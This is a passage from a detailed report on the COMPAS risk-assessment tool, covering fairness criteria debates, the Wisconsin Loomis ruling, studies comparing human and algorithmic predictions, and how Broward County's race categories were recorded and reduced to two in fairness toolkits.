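Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, imagines a teacher grading two discussion sections of 30 papers each. In Section 1, 20 papers deserve an A and 10 deserve a B. In Section 2, 10 deserve an A and 20 deserve a B. The teacher's Bs are right 80 percent of the time in both sections, with 2 mistakes among the 10 Bs in Section 1 and 4 among the 20 in Section 2. So 2 of the 20 students who deserve an A in Section 1 get a B, or 10 percent, compared with 4 of 10, or 40 percent, in Section 2. One of those four, Filbert, complains that the grading is unfair to Section 2. Long answers that Filbert can complain about the mistake but not about unfairness to the section.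 The teacher would have graded the paper the same way in Section 1, so Filbert has no reason to wish to have been there, and Long argues that without such a reason there is no unfairness between the sections.

The example's false positive rates of 10 and 40 percent are possible only if the A papers in Section 2 look more like B papers than those in Section 1 do. If the teacher misread one A paper in ten at random in both sections, the false positive rates would be equal, but the reliability of the Bs would differ. For an essay, resembling a B paper may be bad luck. In Broward, Black defendants were more likely to have prior arrests, so those who stayed out of trouble more often had a record like that of someone who would not. If police had been quicker to arrest Black people than white people for the same conduct, these defendants would have good reason to wish that they had been white.

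Long partly accepts this. He writes that if judges read COMPAS scores as the risk of reoffending, when the scores measure only the risk of arrest, biased policing makes them miscalibrated. He wants to correct that directly instead of equalising false positive rates, which helps Black defendants here only because they have the higher base rate. He argues that if a county used the score to give cash grants to high-risk people, equal false positive rates would mean a stricter cutoff for Black applicants. This is a good objection to requiring equal false positive rates everywhere, but a weaker one to requiring them only for penalties, and Chouldechova limited her analysis to penalties.

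Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, goes further, with an example that removes base rates from the dispute. People receive coins at random, each labelled with its true chance of landing heads, and then go at random to one of two rooms. An algorithm reads the label and predicts heads if the chance is above one half. In room A, 12 people have coins marked 0.75 and 8 have coins marked 0.125. In room B, 10 people have 0.6 and 10 have 0.4. If the coins land as often as their labels suggest, half the people in each room get heads, and yet:

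| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 60% |

The algorithm ignores the rooms and makes the best possible use of the labels, so it is hard to see how it could be unfair to room B. Hedden concludes that of the eleven statistical criteria he examines, only calibration could be a necessary condition of fairness. This does not help Northpointe's case, since predictive parity also fails in the rooms. The example also shows that Long overstates when he says that, with a calibrated score and one cutoff, the group with the higher base rate must have the higher false positive rate. That usually happens, but it depends on how the scores are spread out. With a few more heads in room A, its false positive rate would be lower than room B's.

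A single fair case with unequal error rates refutes the claim that such rates are always unfair. It does not show that the unequal rates in Broward are fair, and Hedden does not claim that they are. He grants that race, unlike a room, shapes the features used in a prediction, and that unequal rates may be evidence of unfairness. In *People are not coins*, Hertweck (2023) presents a reply, written with three colleagues, that morally different types of prediction need different fairness constraints.

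Calibration also has problems as the sole standard of fairness. Corbett-Davies and colleagues describe an official who wants to release every white defendant and detains anyone with a risk above 30 percent. In both groups, 20 percent will reoffend. The official uses Black defendants' records to assign them risks of 10, 20 or 40 percent, but ignores white defendants' records and assigns them all 20 percent. The scores are calibrated and the cutoff is the same for everyone, yet the official detains only Black defendants. In *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, Lippert-Rasmussen argues that people do not think a lack of calibration amounts to unfair bias in ordinary settings such as hiring, and that it is difficult to see why algorithms should be different.

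In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, Hellman (2020) defends a modified version of ProPublica's standard. She argues that predictive parity concerns what a judge should believe about a defendant, while fairness is mostly about how to act. She looks instead at the ratio of false positives to false negatives. In the Broward data, the ratio of the two error rates is 1.6 for Black defendants (44.8% to 28.0%) and 0.5 for white defendants (23.5% to 47.7%), so the tool's errors lean towards overestimating the risk of Black defendants and underestimating that of white defendants. Hellman treats unequal ratios as a reason to suspect that the data are biased or that the tool compounds an earlier injustice, not as unfair in themselves.

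This claim is more defensible than ProPublica's, but it is hard to say how much suspicion a given ratio deserves. The ratios in Hedden's two rooms are 3 and 1, although nothing is wrong in either room. To judge the Broward figures, one would need to know how risk would be distributed there without biased data, which nobody knows. The line between belief and action is also less sharp than Hellman suggests. In Long's example, a score of 8 means an 80 percent risk for white defendants and a 60 percent risk for Black defendants. If a judge detains everyone with an 8, the Black defendants among them are twice as likely as the white defendants to be detained needlessly, so a false belief about the score leads directly to unfair treatment.

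Hellman's main remedy is greater accuracy, which might come from using race to decide which other traits should count for whom. Unstable housing, for instance, might predict new arrests better for white defendants than for Black ones. The Broward data offer little support so far. Corbett-Davies and colleagues found that adding race to their model did not improve it, although the public file contains only a few traits and nothing on housing. Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt, in *The Implicit Fairness Criterion of Unconstrained Learning*, proved that a learned score violates equalised odds more strongly as it gets closer to the best possible score for its data. Better use of the same traits therefore does not close the gap, but new information that brings the tool nearer to perfect prediction could.

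### Where the base rates come from

The figures of 51.4 and 39.4 percent used in all of these arguments are rates of rearrest, which can differ from rates of reoffending. Equal shares of the two groups could have reoffended and still produced these figures if Black reoffenders were about 1.3 times as likely as white reoffenders to be arrested. In that case, the mathematical conflict would be partly due to policing.

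The argument is sound, but the size of the effect is unknown because nobody has measured undetected crime among these defendants. The effect is probably smaller for serious violence. Corbett-Davies and colleagues cite research in which the racial make-up of people arrested for violent offences matches victims' reports of offenders' race. The argument also leads to a different remedy from equal error rates. If the label is wrong, the false positive rates calculated from it are wrong too, so equalising them would not correct the error.

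### Methods that split the difference

Some researchers accept the conflict and look for a compromise. *Beyond Incompatibility* (Zehlike, Loosley and colleagues, 2022) proposes an algorithm called FAIM (Fair Interpolation Method) and tests it on the COMPAS dataset. For each group, FAIM computes three adjustments to the scores, one to achieve calibration and one for each of Kleinberg's balance conditions. The user gives each condition a weight, and FAIM blends the three versions into a rule that can convert any new score. It does this using optimal transport, a mathematical technique for turning one distribution into another with as little movement as possible. Zehlike and colleagues argue that this approach suits the law, which often balances competing rights instead of giving one absolute priority.

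FAIM is still subject to the theorem, as its developers acknowledge. A compromise score partly violates each condition, and the weights express in numbers the same moral choice that divided Northpointe and ProPublica. Because the conversion depends on the defendant's group, it is also open to the same legal objection as race-specific cutoffs. Zehlike and colleagues report that an earlier method, by Pleiss and others, could keep calibration and equalise just one of the error rates in a relaxed form, but only by doing the equivalent of replacing some predictions with random ones.

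Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, instead replace calibration with a weaker criterion, Spanning, which keeps some of its useful properties and is compatible with equalised odds outside trivial cases. By Kleinberg's theorem, a score that meets both criteria still cannot be calibrated when base rates differ and prediction is imperfect, so a judge could not read its numbers as probabilities of recidivism.

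*Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* (2023) addresses a related conflict, between predictive parity and equal shares of each group being rated higher risk. It splits the racial difference in predictions into a direct effect of race, an indirect effect through things like prior offences, and a remainder due to associations with age and sex. A court then decides which of these a tool may reflect. In the COMPAS example, an imagined court allows only the remainder, and the paper concludes that Northpointe's predictions violate legal doctrines of fairness. That conclusion depends largely on the imagined ruling, and could change if the court also allowed prior offences to count. The paper also wrongly describes COMPAS as using race as an input and the Broward defendants as being on parole. Its analysis reduces the dataset's race categories to white and non-white.

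Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, doubts that any of these measures is the right target. He argues that most definitions of algorithmic fairness reflect the decision-maker's interests, and that researchers should study how automated decisions affect people's welfare, both between groups and within them. For pretrial scores, that means focusing less on the score and more on what happens to people who get a high one. Corbett-Davies and colleagues mention community supervision as an alternative to jail. Using it would leave every rate in the equation unchanged, but a false positive would no longer mean months in jail.

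## What do courts do with the score, and would something simpler do as well?

In Wisconsin, a high COMPAS score can count against a defendant who hopes for probation instead of prison. In July 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court held in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* that judges may consider the score at sentencing, as long as it does not decide the sentence. The justices had never seen the formula. They repeatedly asked the lawyers on both sides how COMPAS works but, one justice later wrote, got few answers.

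### The Loomis case

Prosecutors in La Crosse County charged Eric Loomis with five offences over a drive-by shooting, saying he had driven the car. Loomis denied any part in the shooting and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The prosecutors dropped the other three on the understanding that the judge could still weigh them at sentencing.

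The judge ordered a presentence report on Loomis's background. The attached COMPAS bar charts put him at high risk on all three scales: pretrial, general and violent reoffending. The report included a caution that risk scores are not meant to determine how severe a sentence is or whether someone goes to prison, but the prosecutor still cited them as factors in the sentence. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record under earlier supervision and the risk assessment, and sentenced him to six years in prison and five under supervision in the community.

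Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing, arguing that the court had violated his right to due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. He objected to judges using COMPAS risk scores at sentencing, but not to corrections staff using the tool.

Loomis's main complaint was that he could not check the score because Northpointe would not disclose its weights. Defendants have a right to a sentence based on accurate information. The court replied that he had seen the same report as the judge. He could correct the 21 questions and answers about his criminal record that it listed, and he could argue that other facts showed the score to be wrong. But the weights were still secret, so Loomis could confirm that he had 12 earlier arrests but could not find out how much they had added to his score.

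He also argued that a sentence must fit the individual, whereas COMPAS describes groups. Wisconsin's corrections department warns that a young, unemployed person with an early first arrest and a history of failed supervision will score medium or high for violence without ever having committed a violent offence. The court agreed that basing a sentence mainly on the score would raise a due process problem, but thought that the score gives the judge more information when it is one factor among several. It expected judges to depart from the score when it did not fit, as the department expects its staff to do in about 10 percent of cases.

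The last argument concerned sex, and the two sides disagreed about how COMPAS uses it. Loomis believed that COMPAS counts being male as a risk factor. The state said that it scores men and women the same way and then ranks each person against a norm group of their own sex, which fits the separate male and female norm groups in Northpointe's guide. The court found both methods acceptable, because men reoffend more often on average and a tool that ignored this would misjudge both sexes. Loomis cited a 1976 case in which the US Supreme Court struck down, despite the state's supporting statistics, an Oklahoma law that set a higher beer-buying age for men. But that ruling rested on the equal protection clause, and Loomis had not made an equal protection claim. It remains open in Wisconsin whether a score adjusted for sex would survive such a claim.

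### What the court allowed

Under the ruling, a judge may use a COMPAS score as one factor in diverting low-risk offenders from prison, in assessing whether someone can be supervised safely in the community, and in setting the terms of probation and supervision. A judge may not use it to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, or as the deciding factor in whether community supervision is safe. The judge must also give independent reasons for the sentence.

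These rules are hard to tell apart in practice. A judge who concludes that a person cannot be supervised safely in the community will usually send that person to prison, so a score that is allowed to inform the first decision will influence the second. Chief Justice Roggensack clarified in a concurring opinion that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it, but an appeals court can rarely tell which a judge did. In Loomis's case, the justices concluded that the trial judge had given the score little or no weight, mainly because the judge later said the sentence would have been the same without it.

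The court also required every presentence report with a COMPAS score to carry five warnings:

- Northpointe has invoked trade secrecy to withhold how it weighs the factors and calculates the scores.
- The scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not particular high-risk individuals.
- Some studies have raised the question whether the scores disproportionately rate minority offenders as higher risk.
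- The tool compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has yet validated it on a Wisconsin population, and such tools need constant monitoring and new norms as populations change.
- Northpointe developed COMPAS for corrections departments' decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

The warning about minority offenders draws partly on ProPublica's analysis, which was seven weeks old at the time. All five warnings call for caution, but none specifies how much a judge should discount a score of 8. Justice Abrahamson, who concurred, wanted judges to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record in each case. She also objected that her colleagues had refused to let Northpointe file a brief explaining COMPAS, writing that the court needed all the help it could get.

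Loomis took the case to the US Supreme Court. SCOTUSblog's *Loomis v. Wisconsin* lists his two questions, one about secrecy and one about scores that take "gender and race into account", although race is not an input to COMPAS. The Court declined to hear the case in 2017, according to Wikipedia's *Loomis v. Wisconsin*, so the state court's ruling binds only Wisconsin. The law journal comment *Algorithmic Injustice* argues that the state court failed to protect defendants' rights.

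### Untrained people against COMPAS

The Wisconsin court assumed that the score gives judges useful information. In January 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid of Dartmouth College published an experiment that cast doubt on this. They selected 1,000 defendants from ProPublica's Broward file and recruited 400 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each participant read short descriptions of 50 defendants, which gave their sex, age, current charge and number of earlier adult and juvenile offences, and predicted whether each would commit another crime within two years. After each prediction, participants learned whether it was right.

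The participants were right 62 percent of the time on average, and COMPAS was right 65 percent of the time. About 48 percent of these defendants were arrested again, so someone who answered "no" every time would have been right 52 percent of the time. Dressel and Farid also built a statistical model with only two inputs, age and number of prior convictions. Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018) reported that this model matched COMPAS's accuracy.

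In its response, equivant suspected that Dressel and Farid had built and tested the two-input model on the same data, which makes a model look better than it is. It added that matching predictions from so many people confirmed the quality of COMPAS. Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues, who had no ties to the company, criticized the part of the experiment that used human participants. In *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid*, they argued that the experiment had trained participants by telling them the right answer 50 times, and had shown them little except facts known to predict reoffending. A judge gets a thick file, much of it irrelevant, and seldom learns what became of the defendant. They also pointed out that COMPAS's small lead was statistically significant.

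One of their weaker objections is that participants may have searched the web for the best predictors of crime to win a $5 bonus. They reproduce such a search, which turns up age, sex and criminal history. But if a quick search can bring an untrained person close to COMPAS, that supports Dressel and Farid.

Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, put the main objections to the test. They reran the experiment with 645 participants, who gave probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers, and only a randomly chosen part of them got feedback. They also added new prediction tasks. One was to predict arrests for violent crime in Broward, which are much rarer. The results for Broward were:

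| Correct predictions | Any new arrest (48% had one) | New violent arrest (11% had one) |
|---|---|---|
| People with feedback | 64% | 83% |
| People without feedback | 62% | 60% |
| COMPAS | 65% | 89% |
| Logistic regression on the same facts | 68% | 89% |
| Answering "no" every time | 52% | 89% |

Dressel and Farid's result held up for predictions of any new arrest, even without feedback. People without feedback did far worse than COMPAS at predicting violent arrests because they greatly overestimated the risk, even though they were told in the instructions how rare such arrests were. COMPAS was 89 percent accurate on violent arrests, about the same as answering "no" for everyone.

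Lin and colleagues therefore also checked how well people and models ranked defendants by risk. They mainly used two other groups of offenders, scored with the Level of Service Inventory–Revised, a version of the Canadian tool that Brennan had set out to improve on. Participants who saw only a few basic facts ranked offenders about as well as the statistical models did. Other participants saw ratings on ten risk factors, such as employment and drinking, and did no better, but the models improved. Among 1,954 people on probation in a southwestern state, the half that participants judged riskiest contained 58 percent of those who later went back to prison, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. The half that the Inventory ranked riskiest contained 74 percent, and the half that the researchers' own model ranked riskiest contained 80 percent.

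Courtrooms are closer to the conditions in which people predicted less accurately than the statistical tools, although the participants were not judges and all of the extra facts they saw were relevant. So the study is good evidence for using some statistical tool, but weaker evidence for using COMPAS, because a logistic regression on five facts predicted new arrests in general slightly better and violent ones equally well. Lin and colleagues also answered equivant's suspicion, at least for a five-fact model, by fitting theirs to 6,214 other defendants and testing it on the original 1,000. But those defendants also came from Broward, which favors the regression over a product that Northpointe built on data from elsewhere. A county that wanted to replace COMPAS with a short formula would have to fit and test the formula on its own defendants.

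Adding inputs can even make a model worse at predicting crime if the records show only arrests. Where police patrol heavily, for example, the place of an arrest helps predict the next arrest but does little to predict the next crime. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* examined this with 25,918 felony cases from a large American county. The study had to simulate actual offending because nobody can observe it, so it illustrates the mechanism but does not measure how large the effect is.

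### Age and the secret formula

In *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, the computer scientists Cynthia Rudin, Caroline Wang and Beau Coker tried to recover part of the formula from the published scores. They explain that only age and age at first arrest lower a COMPAS score, so the lowest raw score at each age should belong to someone whose current arrest is their first and who has no other risk factors. Under the linear equation in Northpointe's guide, these lowest scores would decline in a straight line with age. In Broward, the decline instead slows with age. The lowest general recidivism score drops by 0.056 a year up to age 33, by 0.033 a year from then until about 50, and by 0.021 a year after that.

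Going from age 20 to 30 lowers the raw score by 0.56, 2.8 times the width of a decile (0.20) in the middle of Northpointe's pooled norm group.

The finding weakens ProPublica's regression, which sorted defendants into three broad age bands. The median Black defendant in Broward was 27 at the time of scoring and the median white defendant was 33, so the regression may have attributed some of the effect of youth to race. After subtracting the age curve, Rudin, Wang and Coker found that adding race hardly improved their predictions of the rest of the score, but those predictions were poor with or without race. The result makes ProPublica's 45 percent unreliable but doesn't show that the true figure is zero.

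Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza, researchers at Northpointe, wrote a reply, which Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) quote at length and answer in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*. Jackson and Mendoza called the printed equation "a clearly informal description" for practitioners and said that variable transformations were beyond the guide's scope, which all but concedes that COMPAS transforms age before weighting it. They had a better point about criminal history, on which the score had seemed to depend only weakly. COMPAS counts arrests, but the outside researchers had counted charges. When the outside researchers repeated the analysis with arrests, a clearer relationship began to appear.

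Jackson and Mendoza also wrote that every agency using COMPAS already has full access to its variables, logic and scoring process. Rudin and colleagues answered that "agency" does not include the person being scored. It may not include the courts either. If the statement was true of Wisconsin in 2016, the corrections department could have settled how COMPAS uses sex, a question the justices had to leave open.

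Secrecy also makes it harder to challenge a decision based on a mistake. Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner, was denied parole after someone entered wrong information into his COMPAS assessment. He noticed the error only afterwards and could not get the decision changed because he could not show that it had affected his score. If 1 percent of answers were wrong and errors occurred independently, about three in four questionnaires with 137 answers would contain at least one error, and about one in five would have an error among the 25 items that Northpointe's guide lists for the recidivism score. Rudin, Wang and Coker overstate the problem when they argue that this error rate would put several mistakes into almost every questionnaire. A public formula lets the defence or the judge recalculate the score, but it does not prevent such mistakes. In California, someone mistyped a defendant's record into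 a much simpler scoring system, and the defendant was released and killed a bystander.

The researchers also list people with long records and low violence scores. One had 22 arrests and 40 charges, including robbery with a deadly weapon, and got a 1. They write that such scores should be impossible unless the data were wrong or incomplete. Northpointe's example of the 51-year-old with a violent record and a score of 3 suggests that age can lower a score a lot. A score of 1 is harder to explain, and without the weights nobody outside the company and its clients can tell whether it is an error.

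Even a correct score is difficult for a judge to combine with other facts. Suppose a judge regards a 19-year-old's youth as a reason for leniency. COMPAS has already raised the score because of it, and the judge cannot see by how much. The law professor Brandon Garrett, whom Rudin and colleagues quote, noted that the Wisconsin court left judges free to discount a score that they understand no better than the defence does.

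Rudin and colleagues prefer rules short enough to state in a sentence. One such rule, which a computer derived from the Broward data, predicts a new arrest for men aged 19 or 20, for anyone aged 21 or 22 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. They do not recommend this rule, but anyone can read it and object to it. Simple rules do not eliminate the racial gap. Predicting a new arrest for everyone aged 24 or under produces a false positive rate about 10 percentage points higher for Black defendants than for white ones, compared with 21 points for COMPAS.

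### Do the scores change what judges do?

Loomis's judge said the score had made no difference, but it did in another Wisconsin case, which ProPublica described in *Machine Bias*. Paul Zilly had stolen a lawnmower and some tools, and the prosecutor recommended a year in the county jail. After seeing Zilly's COMPAS scores, the judge imposed two years in state prison instead. Brennan, the tool's co-creator, testified at a later hearing that he had not designed it for sentencing. The judge then cut the term to 18 months and said it would probably have been 18 months from the start without COMPAS. The Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016), a summary of the Loomis ruling for defence lawyers, opens with Brennan's point that the tool was not designed for sentencing.

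A single case cannot show how often this happens, and most of the systematic studies concern other tools. The best known of these tools is the Public Safety Assessment, which the Arnold Foundation developed for pretrial decisions. It uses nine facts about a person's age, current charge and record, needs no interview, and has published weights.

Kentucky made risk assessment a mandatory part of bail decisions in 2011, at first with its own tool and from 2013 with the Public Safety Assessment. Megan Stevenson studied more than a million criminal cases there for *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018). Judges released slightly more people after the law took effect, but the change faded as they returned to their old habits. Once she allowed for regional trends, she found no effect on racial disparities in pretrial detention. In Dane County, Wisconsin, Kosuke Imai and colleagues ran a randomised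 trial in which a judge saw the Public Safety Assessment in only some cases. Seeing it had little effect on the judge's decisions overall or on the racial differences in them.

Other researchers are more optimistic. *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning for Criminal Recidivism* states that risk assessments have already reduced costs, racial disparity and incarceration in some places, citing one 2017 study by the criminologist Richard Berk. That claim is about risk assessment in general, so it does not show what effect COMPAS has.

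These studies matter for the bias dispute because both sides measured ratings, not detention. The gap in false positive rates doesn't show how many defendants judges kept in jail because of a high score. If judges in Broward followed the scores closely, the gap in ratings would become a gap in detention, but most of it would not if they behaved like the judges in Kentucky.

### Where COMPAS is in use

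Dartmouth's 2018 announcement put the number of people assessed with COMPAS since 1998 at more than a million. The evidence on individual jurisdictions is scattered and mostly old. The most recent comes from New Mexico, where the UNM Institute for Social Research's *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center* (2026) examines four years of the tool's use at a county jail. The other entries here come from studies and documents that the Wisconsin justices cited:

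| Jurisdiction | Adoption and testing |
|---|---|
| Wisconsin | The corrections department chose COMPAS as its statewide tool in 2012. By July 2016 nobody had completed a validation on the state's own population. |
| New York | A state study of people on probation found the recidivism scale's accuracy satisfactory in 2012. |
| California | In 2007 reviewers could not recommend COMPAS for use on individuals. A 2010 study for the corrections department called it reliable, with a value of 0.70 for general recidivism, the conventional standard, but a lower one for violence. |
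| Broward County, Florida | Researchers evaluated the tool for the sheriff's office in 2010. |
| Bernalillo County, New Mexico | The University of New Mexico published a validation at the county jail in 2026. |

None of these documents records an agency dropping COMPAS. But all except the one from New Mexico are at least ten years old, so they cannot show which agencies still use it.

The New Mexico study also illustrates a difficulty in validating a tool with so many uses. COMPAS includes a scale that predicts misconduct inside a jail or prison, which is what jail staff need to know when deciding where to house someone. But according to the UNM Institute for Social Research, most validation studies have instead tested whether the tool predicts new offences after release.

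## Where do the dataset's six race categories come from?

COMPAS does not ask about race, so ProPublica had to find each defendant's race elsewhere. ProPublica used the classifications of the Broward County Sheriff's Office, which put each defendant in one of six categories. The published files label them African-American, Caucasian, Hispanic, Asian, Native American and Other. Responsibly's *Datasets*, the toolkit's guide to its built-in data, gives the counts for the 6,172-person sample:

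| Category | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| African-American | 3,175 | 51.4% |
| Caucasian | 2,103 | 34.1% |
| Hispanic | 509 | 8.2% |
| Other | 343 | 5.6% |
| Asian | 31 | 0.5% |
| Native American | 11 | 0.2% |

The racial mix stayed nearly the same when ProPublica trimmed the file from 7,214 people to 6,172. The trimming removed 14 percent of the 3,696 Black defendants, 14 percent of the 2,454 white defendants and 16 percent of the 1,064 people in the other four categories.

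The two smallest categories are too small to support any conclusion. ProPublica kept all six in its regression and estimated that a Native American defendant's odds of a medium or high score were about four times those of a comparable white defendant. The estimate is based on 11 people, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.9 to 18 times.

### Who decided each person's race

The dataset does not show how the sheriff's office determined a person's race. Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness*, report that Jeff Larson, one of the ProPublica reporters, told them in August 2019 that he did not know, three years after the data became public. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* found the COMPAS dataset in 81 fairness papers published between 2014 and mid-2021, and uses the term "documentation debt" for what a field builds up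 when it relies on poorly documented data. The survey's example is the German Credit dataset, another popular benchmark. Many papers use it to measure fairness between men and women, although existing documentation shows that the data do not reliably identify a person's sex.

Police forces have no common method for recording race. According to Hanna and colleagues, some rely on what people say about themselves, some on state records and some on what staff observe. The sociologist Pamela Oliver, who studies racial disparities in incarceration in Wisconsin, told the researchers that one person's recorded race can differ between records within a single jurisdiction. ProPublica linked its sources by name and date of birth, so a conflicting entry in another record would not have appeared in the finished file.

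Officers' entries may be less reliable for some groups than for others. A study by Lum and colleagues, cited by Bao and colleagues, found that officers recorded race inconsistently for everyone except people they designated as Black. If that was also true in Broward, the African-American category is the most dependable of the six, and most of the errors are in the other five. But consistent entries can still be incomplete. If officers always record a Black Cuban man as Black, none of his records will show that he is Hispanic.

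Recording Hispanic people as white, or the reverse, could affect the dispute over bias, and ProPublica's regression allows a rough estimate of how much. Its baseline defendant, a white man, had a 17.9 percent chance of a medium or high score, compared with 12.4 percent for an otherwise identical Hispanic man and 25.9 percent for an otherwise identical Black man. If, for illustration, one in ten people recorded as Caucasian would have called themselves Hispanic, and COMPAS scored them like the people recorded as Hispanic, the chance for the remaining white men would be 18.5 percent. The gap between them and otherwise identical Black men would shrink from 8 percentage points to about 7.5.

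Errors on that scale would barely change the comparison between Black and white defendants, but they would distort findings about Hispanic defendants much more. If one in ten of the 2,103 defendants recorded as white, or 210 people, were Hispanic, the true Hispanic group would number about 719, and the 509 in the file would leave out 29 percent of it.

### One value per person

The file lists exactly one race for each defendant, so nobody is recorded as both African-American and Hispanic. Someone at the sheriff's office who recorded a Black woman from the Dominican Republic had to choose one. If staff usually chose African-American, the Hispanic category leaves out most Black Hispanic defendants, and the African-American category includes Hispanic defendants whom researchers cannot identify.

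The column also has no value for people of more than one race. Nationally, 2.9 percent of people reported two or more races in the 2010 census and 10.2 percent did in 2020 (Contreras, 2026, *Fight over race questions intensifies ahead of 2030 Census deadline*). In a group of 6,172 people, those shares would be about 180 and 630 people, but neither figure is an estimate for Broward, because the county's population differs from the nation's. The Census Bureau attributes a substantial part of the increase to better question design, coding and processing, so the size of this group depends heavily on how a form asks about race.

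Pacific Islanders have no category of their own either. Broward staff may have recorded them as Asian or as Other. The Other category is eight times as large as the Asian and Native American categories combined, and the file does not show whether its members have anything in common. An error rate for this category covers people whom the sheriff's office grouped together only because they did not fit elsewhere.

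These losses occurred before ProPublica received the data. Toolkits then usually reduce the six categories to two.

### How the federal standard changed

Hanna and colleagues observe that Broward's list is almost the same as the census categories, except that it omits Native Hawaiians and other Pacific Islanders and treats Hispanic as a race instead of an ethnicity. Bao and colleagues make the same criticism.

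The census categories come from Statistical Policy Directive No. 15, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget uses to standardise data on race and ethnicity across federal agencies. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Revisions to Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* (2026), the original 1977 directive listed four races: American Indian or Alaskan Native, Asian or Pacific Islander, Black, and White. It listed Hispanic origin separately, as an ethnicity. For people of mixed background, agencies were to choose the category that "most closely reflects the individual's recognition in his community". A 1997 revision split Asian and Pacific Islander into two categories and made self-identification the preferred method, except where it is more practical for an observer to identify the person.

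Hanna and colleagues suggest that Broward's list may go back to the 1977 directive. That would explain why Pacific Islanders have no separate category, but nobody has confirmed the link. The directive also governs federal data, not a county's jail records. Even if the 1997 version had applied in Broward, an officer who judged race by sight might not have broken it, because observation is arguably more practical during an arrest.

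In March 2024 the office revised the directive again. According to the Office of Management and Budget's summary of the new rules, *Statistical Policy Directive No. 15*, agencies must use one combined question, "What is your race and/or ethnicity?", and encourage people to select every option that applies. Hispanic or Latino is now an option in the same list as Black and White. The list also has a new option, Middle Eastern or North African, for people whom agencies previously had to count as White.

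The main reason for the change was that many Latinos did not identify with any race on the old list. According to Michigan Public's *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census* (2026), a growing number had chosen "Some other race" on the census, which made the racial data imprecise and anti-discrimination laws harder to enforce. In a Census Bureau experiment alongside the 2010 census, people were more likely to answer a combined question than a separate one on Hispanic origin. Some researchers worry, however, that a combined question will make statistics about Afro-Latinos less detailed, because it blurs the distinction between race and ethnicity.

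The two federal versions and the Broward column would record the same people differently:

| How the person identifies | Broward column | 1997 federal standard | 2024 federal standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black and Hispanic | African-American or Hispanic, but not both | Race: Black. Ethnicity: Hispanic | Black and Hispanic |
| Black and white | One of the six values | Black and white | Black and white |
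| Samoan | No matching value | Pacific Islander | Pacific Islander |
| Lebanese | No matching value | White | Middle Eastern or North African |

### The revised standard in 2026

The 2024 revision is still in force, but the government has repeatedly extended the deadlines for complying with it. In September 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (2025) postponed two deadlines but said the new provisions "continue to be in effect". Agencies now have until 28 September 2029 to make their forms comply. In March 2026 the office gave them another year, until March 2027, to submit their plans for doing so.

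Some agencies have already changed their surveys, but the Census Bureau has not changed its largest one, the American Community Survey. Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Quietly Scraps Plan for Improved Data Collection* (2026) reported that the bureau had confirmed as late as April that the 2027 survey would use the new question. The bureau announced that it would keep the 1997 standards in a notice dated 11 May. A field test for the 2030 census, which ended in August in Alabama and South Carolina, also used the old questions.

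In September 2026 the Census Bureau went further and proposed to stop asking about race and ethnicity in the census. Its *Decennial Census of the Population of Americans* (2026) argues that the count should be "colorblind" and calls race an immaterial characteristic. The public had until 2 November to comment, and the campaign Hands Off Our Census (2026) counted 149,928 submissions. The bureau must send Congress its list of census topics by 1 April 2027.

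Under the proposal, the bureau could still ask about race in other surveys and take it from existing government records, which it already combines to determine people's race when it works with administrative data. Civil rights advocates object that using these records would let the government, rather than the people concerned, determine their race, and that the data would be less accurate. The same objection applies to the Broward column if officers filled it in by sight. Contreras notes that the proposal leaves open whether such records would replace people's own answers in 2030.

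### Is it still wrong to list Hispanic as a race?

When Hanna and colleagues and Bao and colleagues wrote, the federal standard separated Hispanic origin from race. The government combined them in 2024, partly because the separation did not match how many Latinos see themselves. Objecting to the column merely because it lists Hispanic among the races therefore has little force today, although the American Community Survey still separates the two.

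The more serious objection is that the column allows only one answer. A Black Hispanic person could give both answers under the 1997 standard, which used two questions, and can do so under the 2024 standard by selecting two options. The worry about the new federal question is that Afro-Latinos might select only one option or that published statistics might obscure the overlap, whereas the Broward file could not record the overlap at all.

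The revision doesn't fix the other problems either. The column still has no values for Pacific Islanders or multiracial people, and by the 2024 standard it also lacks one for Middle Eastern and North African people. The revision also can't change how Broward staff filled in the records in 2013 and 2014. To recover the missing answers, someone would have to ask the defendants or find other records in which they had described themselves.

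## How do toolkits and papers turn six race categories into two?

Programmers reduce the six categories to two by filtering or merging. Filtering keeps two categories and deletes the records of everyone in the other four, while merging keeps everyone and pools several categories into one. Researchers call both binarisation, the reduction of an attribute with several values to two. In ProPublica's file of 6,172 people, filtering to Black and white defendants deletes 894 people and leaves 5,278. Merging into white and non-white keeps those 894 people but groups them with 3,175 Black defendants.

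Researchers don't have to reduce the race categories themselves, because fairness toolkits come with loaders, functions that fetch ProPublica's file, drop some rows, convert the rest to numbers and return a table ready for training. Whoever wrote the loader has usually decided how to handle race, and a user who accepts the defaults may never notice.

### Three loaders in one toolkit

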